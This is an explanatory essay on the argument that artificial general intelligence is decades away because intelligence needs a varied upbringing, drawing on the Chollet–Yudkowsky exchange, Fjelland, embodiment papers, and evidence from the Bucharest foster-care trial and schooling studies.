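# The case that artificial general intelligence is decades away, and the claim that intelligence needs a varied upbringing

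## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a system that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, whether anyone can build such a system, and when. Some heads of AI companies expect it within a few years, many critics expect it to take decades, and a few philosophers think it will never come.

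The critics have various reasons, and one of them starts from how people come to be intelligent. A person grows up in a family, a language and a culture, runs into all sorts of situations, and ends up different from everyone else. A computer program has no such past, and anyone can shut it down, start it again from the same stored state and watch it do what it did before. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

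1. A varied upbringing, together with the surroundings in which a person lives and acts, forms human general intelligence.
2. A machine that starts again from the same stored state repeats itself.
3. Such a machine therefore lacks whatever makes human intelligence general.
4. Machines that do have it are decades away.

Premise 1 is the upbringing claim. Premises 2 and 3 make up the restart argument, although premise 3 is a conclusion from premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 adds the date.

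The argument begins with how human intelligence came about, because humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that discussions of AI progress often place all minds on one scale from less to more intelligent, with humans as the textbook example of the general kind.

### A chat assistant opened twice

Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant on Monday for a dinner recipe with chickpeas and spinach. The assistant suggests a curry with cashews. She replies that she is allergic to nuts and gets a second recipe without them. On Tuesday she opens a new chat and repeats Monday's question word for word.

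The assistant runs on a language model, a neural network that produces text a word or a piece of a word at a time. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the network, and they normally stay fixed while people use the system. The context is the text and other input that the model receives in a run, and it changed during Monday's chat. By the end it included the curry, the allergy and the request for something else, and the second recipe depended on all of that. Tuesday's chat uses the same weights, but its context contains nothing from Monday, so a new recipe may well include cashews again.

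(Some products save notes about a user and put them into the context of later chats. If the allergy is in such a note, Tuesday's chat is not a fresh start in the strict sense, even though the weights haven't moved.)

"Context" can also mean the surroundings in which a person acts, such as the kitchen, the people at the table or the country. Premise 1 concerns context in this sense, whereas a fresh start wipes context in the language-model sense. The two senses are easy to confuse when reading the premises quickly.

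### AGI and timelines

The loose definition of AGI has shifted. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, common definitions stopped including physical tasks after robots kept failing at jobs like folding laundry and twisting doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work".

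*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), describes AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems "like a human does", at a human level of competence. OpenAI's wording, by contrast, covers only results, so a system could satisfy it with any history, or almost none. The phrase "like a human does" makes it easier to argue that the manner of learning counts too, which a defender of the restart argument will want to do.

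A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist, usually given as probabilities by date. "Decades away" is a vague timeline. Expressed as probabilities, it might mean a small chance of AGI by 2035 and an even chance only after 2050 (these numbers are invented for illustration).

Some forecasts are much more specific than "decades away." *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives its forecast in its title. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. The two forecasts use different definitions of AGI. The 2023 paper was an entry in a contest whose definition required, roughly, AI that performs nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. A superhuman system that cost too much to run would not count, so someone could accept the paper's figure and still expect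 expensive AGI well before 2043. Bouchard requires the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, so a system that had slowly acquired many useful skills would not qualify on the strength of those skills. Two people who both say "AGI is decades away" may therefore mean different things by AGI.

### Where the argument comes from

The four premises in this order are a reconstruction. Various people have written parts of the argument, but it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any of them.

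Premise 1 is the oldest. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom the Rand Corporation engaged as a consultant on AI in 1964, argued that computers could not acquire intelligence at all, because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. Fjelland (2020) gives this summary in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* and revives the argument, saying that computers would have to grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. This objection is about what is missing from the machine's past and its place in the world, and is separate from the objection about repetition after a restart. Fjelland does not hold premise 4. He thinks AGI is impossible in principle, which is a stronger claim than saying it will take decades and offers no date for a forecaster to use.

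Dreyfus was also writing about an older kind of machine, programs that followed explicit rules. Fjelland (2024) recounts in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* that the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig suggested Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* should have had a longer title, limiting it to rule-based systems without learning. The restart argument concerns a newer kind of system, one that has learned a great deal and then stopped learning.

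A likely place to look for the complete argument is among the essays for the Future Fund Worldview Prize, a 2022 competition for work that would inform a charitable fund's assumptions about the future of AI. EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) lists a number of entries that argue against early AGI, several of them by a poster called cveres. One of these, *My argument against AGI*, gives a reason for doubt about AGI that does not involve upbringing or restarts. It is about whether the success of neural networks shows that human thought does not run on symbols. Neural networks can write correct Python, a programming language that is plainly a system of symbols with a grammar. So, cveres argues, a network's success with strings of text reveals little about the grammar behind them, in Python or in English.

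Bouchard's post comes closer, since its earlier title was "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence" and "frozen" fairly describes weights that stay fixed in use. But Bouchard's complaint is about slow and inefficient learning, which is separate from whether a system repeats its answers. A system could learn slowly and give a different answer every time, or learn fast and repeat itself exactly after a reset.

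### Three readings of the upbringing claim

"A varied upbringing forms general intelligence" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The *history* reading is the causal claim that a mind needs a certain kind of past before it can become generally intelligent. Dreyfus took this partly from Martin Heidegger, who held that people have the concept of a hammer or a chair only because they grow up in a culture where they handle such things.

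The *fit* reading is that intelligence, or part of it, consists in suiting one's present surroundings. Fjelland borrows an example from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who also argue that AGI is impossible. How long a speaker should pause in a conversation depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or a row among Parisian intellectuals, on who the other person is, and on whether that person has just looked at a phone. A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) went further, writing that if human cognition emerges where physical, social, emotional and data-processing abilities meet, then "intelligence" without those properties has almost nothing to do with ours.

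The *individuality* reading takes the differences between people as part of what "general" means. People with different lives turn out differently, and a kind of mind that came in only one version would not be general in the human way. How strong this argument is depends on what "general" means. Qiao, commenting on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, notes that someone good at mathematics may be no good at writing a novel, and concludes that "general intelligence" was a weak idea from the start. An answer in *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* says that nearly all humans do, because their minds embed the same general algorithm and differ from a superintelligence in their resources. The two writers could agree on what each person can do and still disagree about whether "general" describes the spread of a person's talents or something underneath that nearly everyone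 shares.

A hypothetical case shows how the readings differ. Someone copies a forty-year-old violinist atom by atom, and the copy plays as well as the original but has had no childhood. If the history reading only describes how minds ordinarily come about, the copy is consistent with it, because her abilities still came from a childhood, though not her own. If it means that nothing without a past of its own can be intelligent, it rules her out by definition. On the fit reading, she is exactly as intelligent as the original, because she does well or badly in the same environments. Anyone who holds the individuality reading has to decide whether the original lost anything when she was copied, since nothing now distinguishes the two violinists.

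### Three readings of "identical outputs"

A model's output is F(W, C, r), where W is the weights, C is the context and r stands for any random numbers used in sampling (choosing words).

*Sameness across restarts* is what the woman with the recipe might notice on Tuesday. W and C are what they were when she first asked on Monday, time has passed, and the output is the same again:

F(W, C, r₁) = F(W, C, r₂)

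Two outputs are "the same" in the strict sense if their text is identical, and in the loose sense if they give the same answer. In a comment on *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, another of cveres's 2022 posts, a reader reported putting each of a set of test questions to a language model five times. One question was what the word "it" referred to in a sentence. Some replies began with "In this sentence" and others with "The word", but the answer was the dog every time, so the replies were the same only in the loose sense.

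*Sameness across copies* concerns many machines at one moment. A company trains a model once and then runs the same weights for all its customers. A LessWrong commenter, tangerine, attributes this to cost, arguing that running a model is so expensive that it pays only if the company serves it unchanged to many clients, who together cover the cost of training. Two strangers who type the same question at the same time are then like one person who asks it twice. The equation above covers both cases, but they bear on the argument differently. Sameness across restarts suggests that the system keeps nothing from one day to the next, while sameness across copies suggests that the system is many instances of one thing rather than an individual.

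*Sameness across different inputs* is another matter altogether:

F(W, C₁, r) = F(W, C₂, r), where C₁ and C₂ differ

Taken literally, this describes a machine whose output never changes, such as a stopped clock or an assistant that answers every question with the chickpea curry. Sceptics do take a looser form seriously, in which the outputs vary with the question but never go beyond what the machine has stored. Fjelland finds it in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, whose robots can repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word after hearing it but never come up with anything new. A machine can have this fault even if it never gives the same output twice. A machine that repeats itself exactly on every restart can also respond differently to every new situation.

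### What kind of claim each premise is

Premise 1 is empirical on the history reading, since studies of how children develop bear on it directly. On the individuality reading, it is mostly about definitions. On the fit reading, it is partly empirical and partly about definitions. How far people's performance depends on their surroundings is a question of fact, but whether to call the fit itself intelligence, or just a condition for showing intelligence, is a choice about words.

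Premise 2 is empirical and unusually easy to test. Anyone can give a freshly started system the same input several times and compare the results, provided they say beforehand in what way the results should be the same and whether they must match letter for letter.

The step to premise 3 depends on a definition of general intelligence and on an assumption missing from the premises. That assumption varies with the reading. For the history reading, it is that a mind with the right kind of past would not repeat itself. For the fit reading, it is that suiting one's surroundings requires carrying something over from one encounter to the next. For the individuality reading, it is that copies with the same weights do not count as different individuals, and here sameness across copies matters more than sameness across restarts.

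Premise 4 is a forecast, and none of the other three includes a date. People who agree that something is missing still give very different timelines. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* summarizes a May 2025 New York Times report in which many scientists say that AGI needs a new idea. According to the report, that idea could come tomorrow, but the industry would then need years to develop it. The EA Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* says the missing breakthroughs "could easily take many decades". *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six gaps, including continual learning (lasting change in what a system can do, from its own experience after training), and says the time needed to close them is hard to predict.

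## The claim that intelligence depends on upbringing and surroundings

In 2017 François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". It states premise 1 unusually concretely, though Chollet was arguing against a runaway process rather than against AGI itself. In that process, somebody builds a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems, the seed AI designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, and human intelligence is soon far behind. Chollet held that this cannot happen because no mind can advance independently of the body, culture and surroundings that make it intelligent.

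Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the reply.

Chollet expected superhuman AI. He wrote that civilization as a whole would create it, "over timescales we can barely comprehend", and denied only that such an AI could then outpace civilization by itself. The essay therefore needs further argument to support premise 3. His remark that people will develop these AIs "collectively over centuries" suggests a very long timeline, though he may have been including the centuries of science already behind us.

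### Chollet's examples and Yudkowsky's replies

In one thought experiment, Chollet imagines putting a newly made human brain into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain comes with expectations about its body: hands that grab, a mouth that sucks, eyes in a head that moves. On this view, human and octopus intelligence are each specialized for their own way of living.

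Yudkowsky treats the outcome as an open empirical matter. In the MIRI reply he uses coin flips to separate two kinds of built-in expectation. One predictor gives heads a 73% chance on every flip, whatever happens. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives

P(heads on the next flip) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If the Laplace predictor starts as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, its first estimate of the chance of heads is also 73/100. If both predictors are then given a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed predictor keeps its estimate of 73%, while the Laplace predictor adjusts. Yudkowsky allows a thousand flips for this, which is optimistic. Seventy heads in 1,000 flips bring the Laplace predictor's estimate down to 143/1,100, or 13%, and it needs about 6,500 flips to get below 8%. If the motor cortex, which controls movement,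 works like the Laplace predictor, it could learn to control an octopus body, but slowly. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know which of the two predictors it resembles.

He also points out that people drive cars and fly aeroplanes with brains that evolved for neither, and that they have walked on the Moon, which an octopus cannot do. The Moon is an awkward example for him, though, because the astronauts depended on a huge inheritance of physics and engineering. A person born 10,000 years ago had much the same brain but, without that inheritance, could not have reached the Moon either.

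That person is one of Chollet's examples. However gifted, she would probably have spoken a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few problems that challenged her. Chollet infers that surroundings limit what people achieve more than brains do. He argues that a superhuman AI placed in a human body in today's world would likewise probably achieve no more than a clever person does. Otherwise, he argues, people with very high IQs would already be solving the great outstanding problems.

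Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI reply that people are a poor sample for judging what a machine could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from his limits about a machine with such advantages. He adds that if opportunities come only in sequence, a faster mind could work through them faster. Both answers are about how quickly a mind could advance from its starting point, and neither disputes what Chollet says about the woman of 10,000 years ago. Yudkowsky doesn't need to dispute it, since a new AI can start with everything people have written down since her time.

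Chollet considers that written record a large part of intelligence itself. He argues that books, computers, mathematics and the internet produce much of what people credit to brains, and that a brain is one module in a larger system. Yudkowsky counters with a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Brains evidently combine poorly when they have to communicate by talking. But Kasparov had studied the games of earlier masters, as champions do, so he also had civilization's help. The match is decent evidence that a crowd thinks inefficiently at any one moment. It doesn't show how far a single mind could get without the work of earlier people.

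In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, Boaz (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone typically doesn't explain a person's influence on history. But he thought that science keeps accelerating because each advance supplies tools for the next, and that a simulated population of even average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

The closest example to the upbringing claim is children who grow up without human culture. Chollet admits that the evidence is scarce, but says that feral children become in effect animals and cannot acquire language after they return. Even if he is right, Yudkowsky offers another explanation in the MIRI reply by comparing their case with eyesight. The visual cortex develops badly without light, but that doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. A species' genes can come to rely on something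 that is always present in its surroundings, because there is no selection pressure to do without it. Yudkowsky thinks that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, humans could very likely have evolved a visual system that wires itself up without light, perhaps from simple patterns that the retina generates. Children have always had other people around them, so their brains may need company in the same way, but that need does not show how much of an adult's intelligence came from the company.

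This reply is a good objection to the inference, but it doesn't show that upbringing supplies little information. Nobody has genes for English, so a child who speaks English got the words and most of the grammar from other people. The same is true of long division. Upbringing clearly supplies a lot of information in some cases and may only trigger development in others, and a child deprived of it altogether loses both the information and the triggers.

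Chollet argues that intelligence depends on particular senses and limbs, a particular environment, "a specific upbringing" and a particular problem to solve, so nobody can raise it at will by improving the brain alone, just as nobody can raise a factory's output by speeding up one conveyor belt. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem to deny that any intelligence is general. Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience, but he objects to the leap from "some" to "a great deal". If an AI needed three days to master an octopus body, its ability would depend on experience, but the dependence would hardly matter. Premise 4 depends on how long the upbringing must take. A human's takes about two decades, and none of Chollet's examples shows that a machine's would have to.

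### How far the Go example reaches

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a machine can become intelligent without an upbringing comes from Go, a board game more than 2,000 years old. Human masters start as children, study a vast store of old games and play against stronger opponents. Fjelland reports that DeepMind's program AlphaGo also trained on human games, 150,000 of them by competent players, and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and was far stronger than any person after three days of self-play. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky asks why an "AGI Zero" couldn't learn reasoning or scientific research the same way, and notes that humanity itself had no outside teacher.

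AlphaGo Zero's programmers did, however, give it the rules, and it could play a whole game very quickly, with a clear winner at the end. Someone learning to run a school has no rulebook, waits years for results, and may then disagree with the parents about whether the results are good. Human civilization did teach itself, as Yudkowsky says, but this took many thousands of years, and contact with the physical world corrected its mistakes. Its history is evidence that learning without a teacher is possible, but gives little reason to think it can be done in three days.

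Many tasks lie between Go and running a school. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, list successes of trial and error outside board games, including the discovery of mathematical algorithms and language models that produce their own practice data and keep only what a verifier accepts. They also list the prediction of protein structures, which fits less well because that system learned from structures that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory. The first two, like Go, have an easy and reliable way to check each attempt. The Go case carries over fairly well to tasks with such a check, but is at best a hint about other tasks.

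In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) raise a different doubt about "AGI Zero", based on how machines acquire desires. They argue that a machine can learn new beliefs, but that a new desire must come from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A general agent needs desires that can direct its behaviour in many contexts, and a desire to win at Go doesn't generate any. So AlphaZero, a related DeepMind program for board games, could not turn itself into a general agent. They accept that people could build one on purpose, so their argument limits how AGI might arise but doesn't rule it out.

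### Older versions of the claim

Upbringing entered the discussion as a way to build intelligent machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested that programmers imitate a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook that has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Turing could accept premise 1 almost word for word and base a plan for AGI on it.

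Chollet's octopus example counts against one part of that plan. Built-in expectations about hands and eyes are mechanism, and if evolution supplied a lot of it, an empty notebook will need more teaching than a child does. Turing's estimate of the work also implies, though he doesn't say so in the passage, that one successful education would be enough for all later machines. Every human child has to start from scratch, but a machine's knowledge can be copied, as Yudkowsky remarks. The copies would all be the same, which is a defect according to the restart argument, but that sameness would make a long upbringing practical.

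Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow explicit rules and experts mostly don't. Experts who try to state the rules they use normally drop back to a lower level of performance. Fjelland explains the idea with an example from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of slight curves, and for a given tilt, the curvature she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. She doesn't know this rule, and knowing it wouldn't help her ride. Such knowledge comes from practice and from instruction by someone who has the skill, and no programmer can copy it from an expert.

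That was a serious problem for programs made of explicit rules, but a neural network doesn't need the rules. Go experts often relied on intuition and could say only that a position had "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to judge positions. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo handled tacit knowledge. Dreyfus's general objection would rule out AGI for any machine without a humanlike past, but his argument about skill supports only the weaker claim that a machine has to learn much of what it knows by example and practice.

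Fjelland tries to keep the strong conclusion in another way. He says Go belongs to an idealized world like that of mathematical physics, while people live in a world where they need to know what causes what, and they find out by intervening. His example is John Snow, a London physician during a cholera epidemic around 1850. Households that got their water from a company with a polluted intake had 315 deaths per 10,000, against 37 for a company with a cleaner source. Snow suspected the water and sealed a pump, and according to Fjelland the epidemic then ended. Fjelland argues that AGI is impossible because a computer can find the correlation in the numbers but cannot seal the pump, since it isn't in the world.

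However, a computer can control a valve. A program connected to laboratory equipment, a robot or another computer can change one thing and record what happens to the rest. Fjelland could reply that being in the world means growing up and belonging to a culture, which controlling a valve does not provide. But he would then no longer be relying on the causal argument, and Dreyfus's original claim would have no new support.

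Fjelland's evidence from conversation is also out of date. He chatted with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, which called one of his questions dumb and then could not explain why. He argued that computers could not pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, because they are not in the world. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 study in which language models passed a Turing test. Fjelland might object to the version of the test, but he based his prediction on the principle that passing requires being in the world, so the result counts against both.

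In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) objects that "a machine is born adult," as if a person were born at 25 and never aged until an organ failed. He draws on the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who describes how children work out what would happen if things were different, invent imaginary worlds and friends, and later use the same ability to change the real world and other people's minds. They also learn to lie along the way. When a colleague told him proudly that machines don't lie, Scaruffi took it as a sign of how far off intelligent machines still were. Yet he calls it "a big unknown" whether anyone could create an equivalent of human intelligence without a formative period. He expects a long wait but doesn't claim that it's impossible. His remark about machines being born adult also fits a program written entirely by hand better than it fits a language model,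 which goes through a long formative period in training before anyone uses it.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a researcher in developmental robotics, shares Chollet's view that no intelligence is truly general. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he says that each kind of intelligence suits its own environment, and that ants solve problems that humans are hopeless at. The human environment is peculiar because other people keep changing it, so children must keep learning new rules and new games.

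Oudeyer bases a research programme on this. His group and a few others built systems with a form of curiosity, which seek out situations where their predictions or control are improving. One of them, with an artificial vocal tract, went through phases very similar to those of infants learning to use their voices, although nobody had programmed the order. Evidently engineers can give a machine something like a course of development. This doesn't settle whether general intelligence needs one, and Oudeyer declines to give a general answer on whether it needs a body.

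### Bodies and grounding

Two papers from January 2026 disagree about whether general intelligence requires a body. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that it does. Ma and Narayanan argue that it requires only grounding, by which they mean a consistent link between symbols and things outside the symbols. For example, a thermometer reading is grounded if it goes up when the room gets warmer.

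| | Fellous and colleagues | Ma and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| What embodiment is | A physical, biological or simulated system that senses and acts on its surroundings and keeps its identity over time | Presence in physical space |
| Whether intelligence needs it | Yes, though it may not be enough | No, but it needs grounding |
| Main reason | All agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies | An agent without a body could have motivation, predict, understand causes and learn from experience |
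| What they concede | Language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence | Artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems |

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "body". A simulated animal in a simulated forest has a body by Fellous and colleagues' definition but not by Ma and Narayanan's, though both groups could accept it as a candidate for intelligence. Both also want an agent that acts and learns from the effects of its actions. Their substantive disagreement is about agents with no body of any kind.

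Ma and Narayanan describe an agent without a body. It is a language model that runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and browses the internet. A cooperative human asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare the returns and put more effort into whatever pays. The human helps by transferring money, completing identity checks and getting past websites that block bots, but may not contribute ideas. The example makes it plausible that planning and learning can happen without a body. It is less convincing as evidence that an agent can manage without one, because this agent uses the human's body and bank account whenever it needs them.

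The argument from known examples has its own weakness, since all agreed examples of intelligence also consist of living cells, and that alone wouldn't prove that cells are necessary. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls this a sample of one and proposes counting a property as a requirement only if lacking it would keep any system, human or not, from becoming competent across some significant class of domains. Bakshi, who works at a law firm, thinks that grounding and the passing on of culture are among many such requirements. The test is useful even for readers who doubt the list. A machine without hands will not separate an egg yolk from the white, one of the jobs that the neuroscientist Joe Paton, in a statement printed by Fellous and colleagues, hopes robots will do. It is much harder to name a class of mathematical problems that a machine would fail because it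 had no hands. Whether the body passes Bakshi's test therefore depends on whether AGI has to include physical skill, and the common definitions mostly no longer require it.

Ma and Narayanan concede that an embodied system would learn physical intuition far more efficiently, and that a body may even be the only workable way to model it. This matters for a forecast, which depends more on what is practicable than on what is possible in theory. If AGI had to include such intuition, its date might depend on progress in robots. But a belief in embodiment doesn't by itself imply a distant date. The computer scientist Christopher Kanan, another contributor to the workshop report, thinks human-like AI will need continual learning and some form of embodiment, and that language models won't achieve it. He still expects the first genuine examples by the mid-2030s.

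### Whether training on text counts as an upbringing

A language model is almost the reverse of Chollet's feral child, who has a body, hunger and a forest to explore but no culture. The model has never been hungry, but its training data contains more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. If Chollet is right that a large part of human intelligence lies in books, mathematics and the internet, training gives the model a bigger share of it than any child gets. Yudkowsky asked in 2017, about an AI with a superhuman brain, "It can't eat the Internet?" On this version of premise 1, the upbringing claim favours language models.

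But text leaves things out. Someone who had read every book about bicycles still wouldn't know how to ride one. Ma and Narayanan consider a related objection, that discrete symbols can't capture everything in the continuous physical world. They answer that, by the sampling theorem, regular samples capture a signal completely if they are taken at more than twice its highest frequency. If a sound contains nothing above 20,000 vibrations a second, slightly more than 40,000 samples a second are enough. Human senses have limits too, so a digital recording can hold everything a listener would notice. This is a good answer for sound and pictures, but it doesn't help with text, because the people who wrote the text had already left out whatever they couldn't put into words.

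Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn about the world from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn the meanings of words from their forms in text. Ma and Narayanan counter with a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which found that language models learn internal representations of space and time. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that text holds only patterns of words. But knowing where places are falls short of knowing how to get around in them, and Paton asks how a model could understand the word "grasp" when it has never grasped anything.

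Another difference is that a child's surroundings respond to what the child does. A toddler who pulls the cat's tail gets scratched. During the main phase of a language model's training, the next passage of text doesn't depend on what the model predicted about the last one. Fellous and colleagues point out that children absorb their culture by imitation and reward throughout a long development, whereas language models get this kind of correction only at the end, through fine-tuning. They call that inefficient, say that it makes the models inflexible, and ask whether a model should have a phase similar to early childhood. The difference is one of degree, since later training does respond to what the model does. In some of this training, people compare the model's answers, and the training shifts its weights towards the answers they preferred. In other training, the model uses a tool and gets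 back a result that depends on what it did.

Text by millions of people is more varied than any single childhood, so it is odd to criticize a language model for a lack of variety. A critic can still object that the model has only read about those lives, and that all its copies share one history. These objections concern taking part in events and being one individual among others, which are different requirements from variety. A machine might meet them by acting and learning over a long period, even if its early experience were rather monotonous.

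## What studies of children and twins show about upbringing and ability

The feral children Chollet cites are weak evidence that intelligence needs a varied upbringing, because nobody examined them before their isolation began. If a child found in a forest at age nine never learns to speak, the isolation may be the cause, but the parents may also have abandoned the child because it was already slow to talk. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare the child with similar children who grew up at home. The few known cases have no such comparison, and often no reliable account of how long the child was alone.

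Disability is a realistic worry here. Researchers in Bucharest screened 187 young children living in institutions because their parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. Nelson (2007) reports that the team excluded 51 of them, more than a quarter, for medical reasons such as genetic syndromes and signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. The other 136 took part in the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which provides much better evidence than any case of a child found in a forest.

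### The Bucharest trial

Earlier studies of orphanages compared children who moved to families with children who stayed behind. Families may have picked the healthier children, so the two groups may have differed before anyone moved. The Bucharest researchers avoided this problem by drawing the children's numbers from a hat. Sixty-eight went to foster families, at an average age of 21 months, and 68 stayed in institutional care. Romania had almost no foster care at the time, so the team recruited and paid 56 foster families. It also followed 72 children from the same maternity hospitals who lived with their biological parents.

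The foster children scored higher than the institutional group at 42 and 54 months, and Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) found in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* that they still did at age 18. The table gives the average scores, on scales where 100 is the average for typical children.

| Age at testing | Institutional group | Foster group | Community group |
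|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| 54 months | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
| 18 years | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |

The three ages used three different tests, so a fall from one row to the next needn't mean anyone lost ability. The differences within a row are more informative. At 18, the researchers estimated the benefit of foster care at 9.0 points, after allowing for participants whose ability was too low for the test to measure. By then 95 of the original 136 remained in the analysis, and the standard error was 4.04, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1 to 17 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that foster care raised IQ, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

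The 9 points probably understate the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution. The team did not interfere when the authorities found other homes for children, and Nelson reports that only 20 of the 68 children in the institutional group still lived in an institution at 54 months. The analysis nevertheless kept all the children in their randomly assigned groups. Many foster placements also broke down later. Humphreys and colleagues tested 49 of the foster children at age 18 and found that 28 had moved at least once.

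Even with foster care, the children stayed far behind the community group. At 18, participants who had ever lived in an institution scored on average about 26 points lower than that group. But children were not abandoned at random. The abandoned children had weighed about 570 grams less at birth, and their mothers may have had worse care during pregnancy, so the 26-point gap can't all be attributed to the institutions.

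At 54 months, children who had moved to a foster family before the age of two scored 85.8 on average, against 76.4 for those who had moved later. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, report that this difference had disappeared by the ages of 8 and 12, while the advantage of foster care itself remained. At 18, earlier placement was again weakly associated with higher scores.

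A second study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romanian institutions. According to Nelson and colleagues, children who arrived before they were six months old had IQs indistinguishable from those of a comparison group of adoptees without such deprivation, while later arrivals scored lower. The study was not randomized, but its result makes it unlikely that a few months of deprivation permanently damages IQ.

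It is harder to say what the institutions lacked. In many such institutions, a few adults look after many children, who all eat, sleep and use the toilet at the same time and have little to look at or listen to. The Bucharest researchers filmed children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months and rated the quality of care. In a statistical model, these ratings accounted for 49% of the effect on IQ at 18, and how securely the child was attached to a caregiver accounted for 71%. The two figures overlap because good care makes secure attachment more likely. Humphreys and colleagues suspect that emotional care mattered more than mental stimulation, but they can't rule out nutrition, schools or neighbourhoods.

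For premise 1, variety is one of several possible explanations for the trial's result. A foster home is more varied than a ward with a fixed timetable, but it also has more conversation and affection, and the trial changed all of these together.

Deprivation didn't affect every ability, either. Nelson and colleagues report that children from the institutions processed faces and emotions about as well as others did. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, a follow-up at an average age of 22.6, found that foster care didn't improve every outcome, since the foster group had larger waists than the institutional group.

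### Schooling and adoption

Few children grow up in anything like those institutions. For other children, school is the part of upbringing whose effect on ability is easiest to estimate, because school rules often give people different amounts of schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 such estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. The gains ranged from about 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year of school, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*.

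The range depends on the method and the stage of schooling. One method compares children born a few weeks apart, on either side of the cut-off date for starting school. They are almost the same age but a full year apart in schooling, and this method gives a gain of 5.23 points for the extra year. Another method uses reforms that raise the school-leaving age, and gives 2.06 points per year. Norway, for example, extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, in different districts at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of more than 100,000 Norwegian men who took a test on entering military service at 19. The study estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each year of school.

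The estimate for higher education, 1.20 points per year, is the least secure of the figures. Researchers get it by comparing people who had similar scores on an earlier test and then spent different lengths of time in education. But one test measures ability imperfectly. Among people with the same earlier score, those who go on to university may already have been more able, and the method would count part of that difference as an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the true effect is smaller and may be zero.

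None of these figures measures the total effect of twelve years of school, because the benefit of one more year may vary with age. A higher score is also not necessarily a gain in general ability. Schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic, which IQ tests include, and *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that schools may also make pupils better at taking tests. Still, an effect of several points on hundreds of thousands of ordinary people is hard to reconcile with the idea that upbringing matters only when it goes badly wrong.

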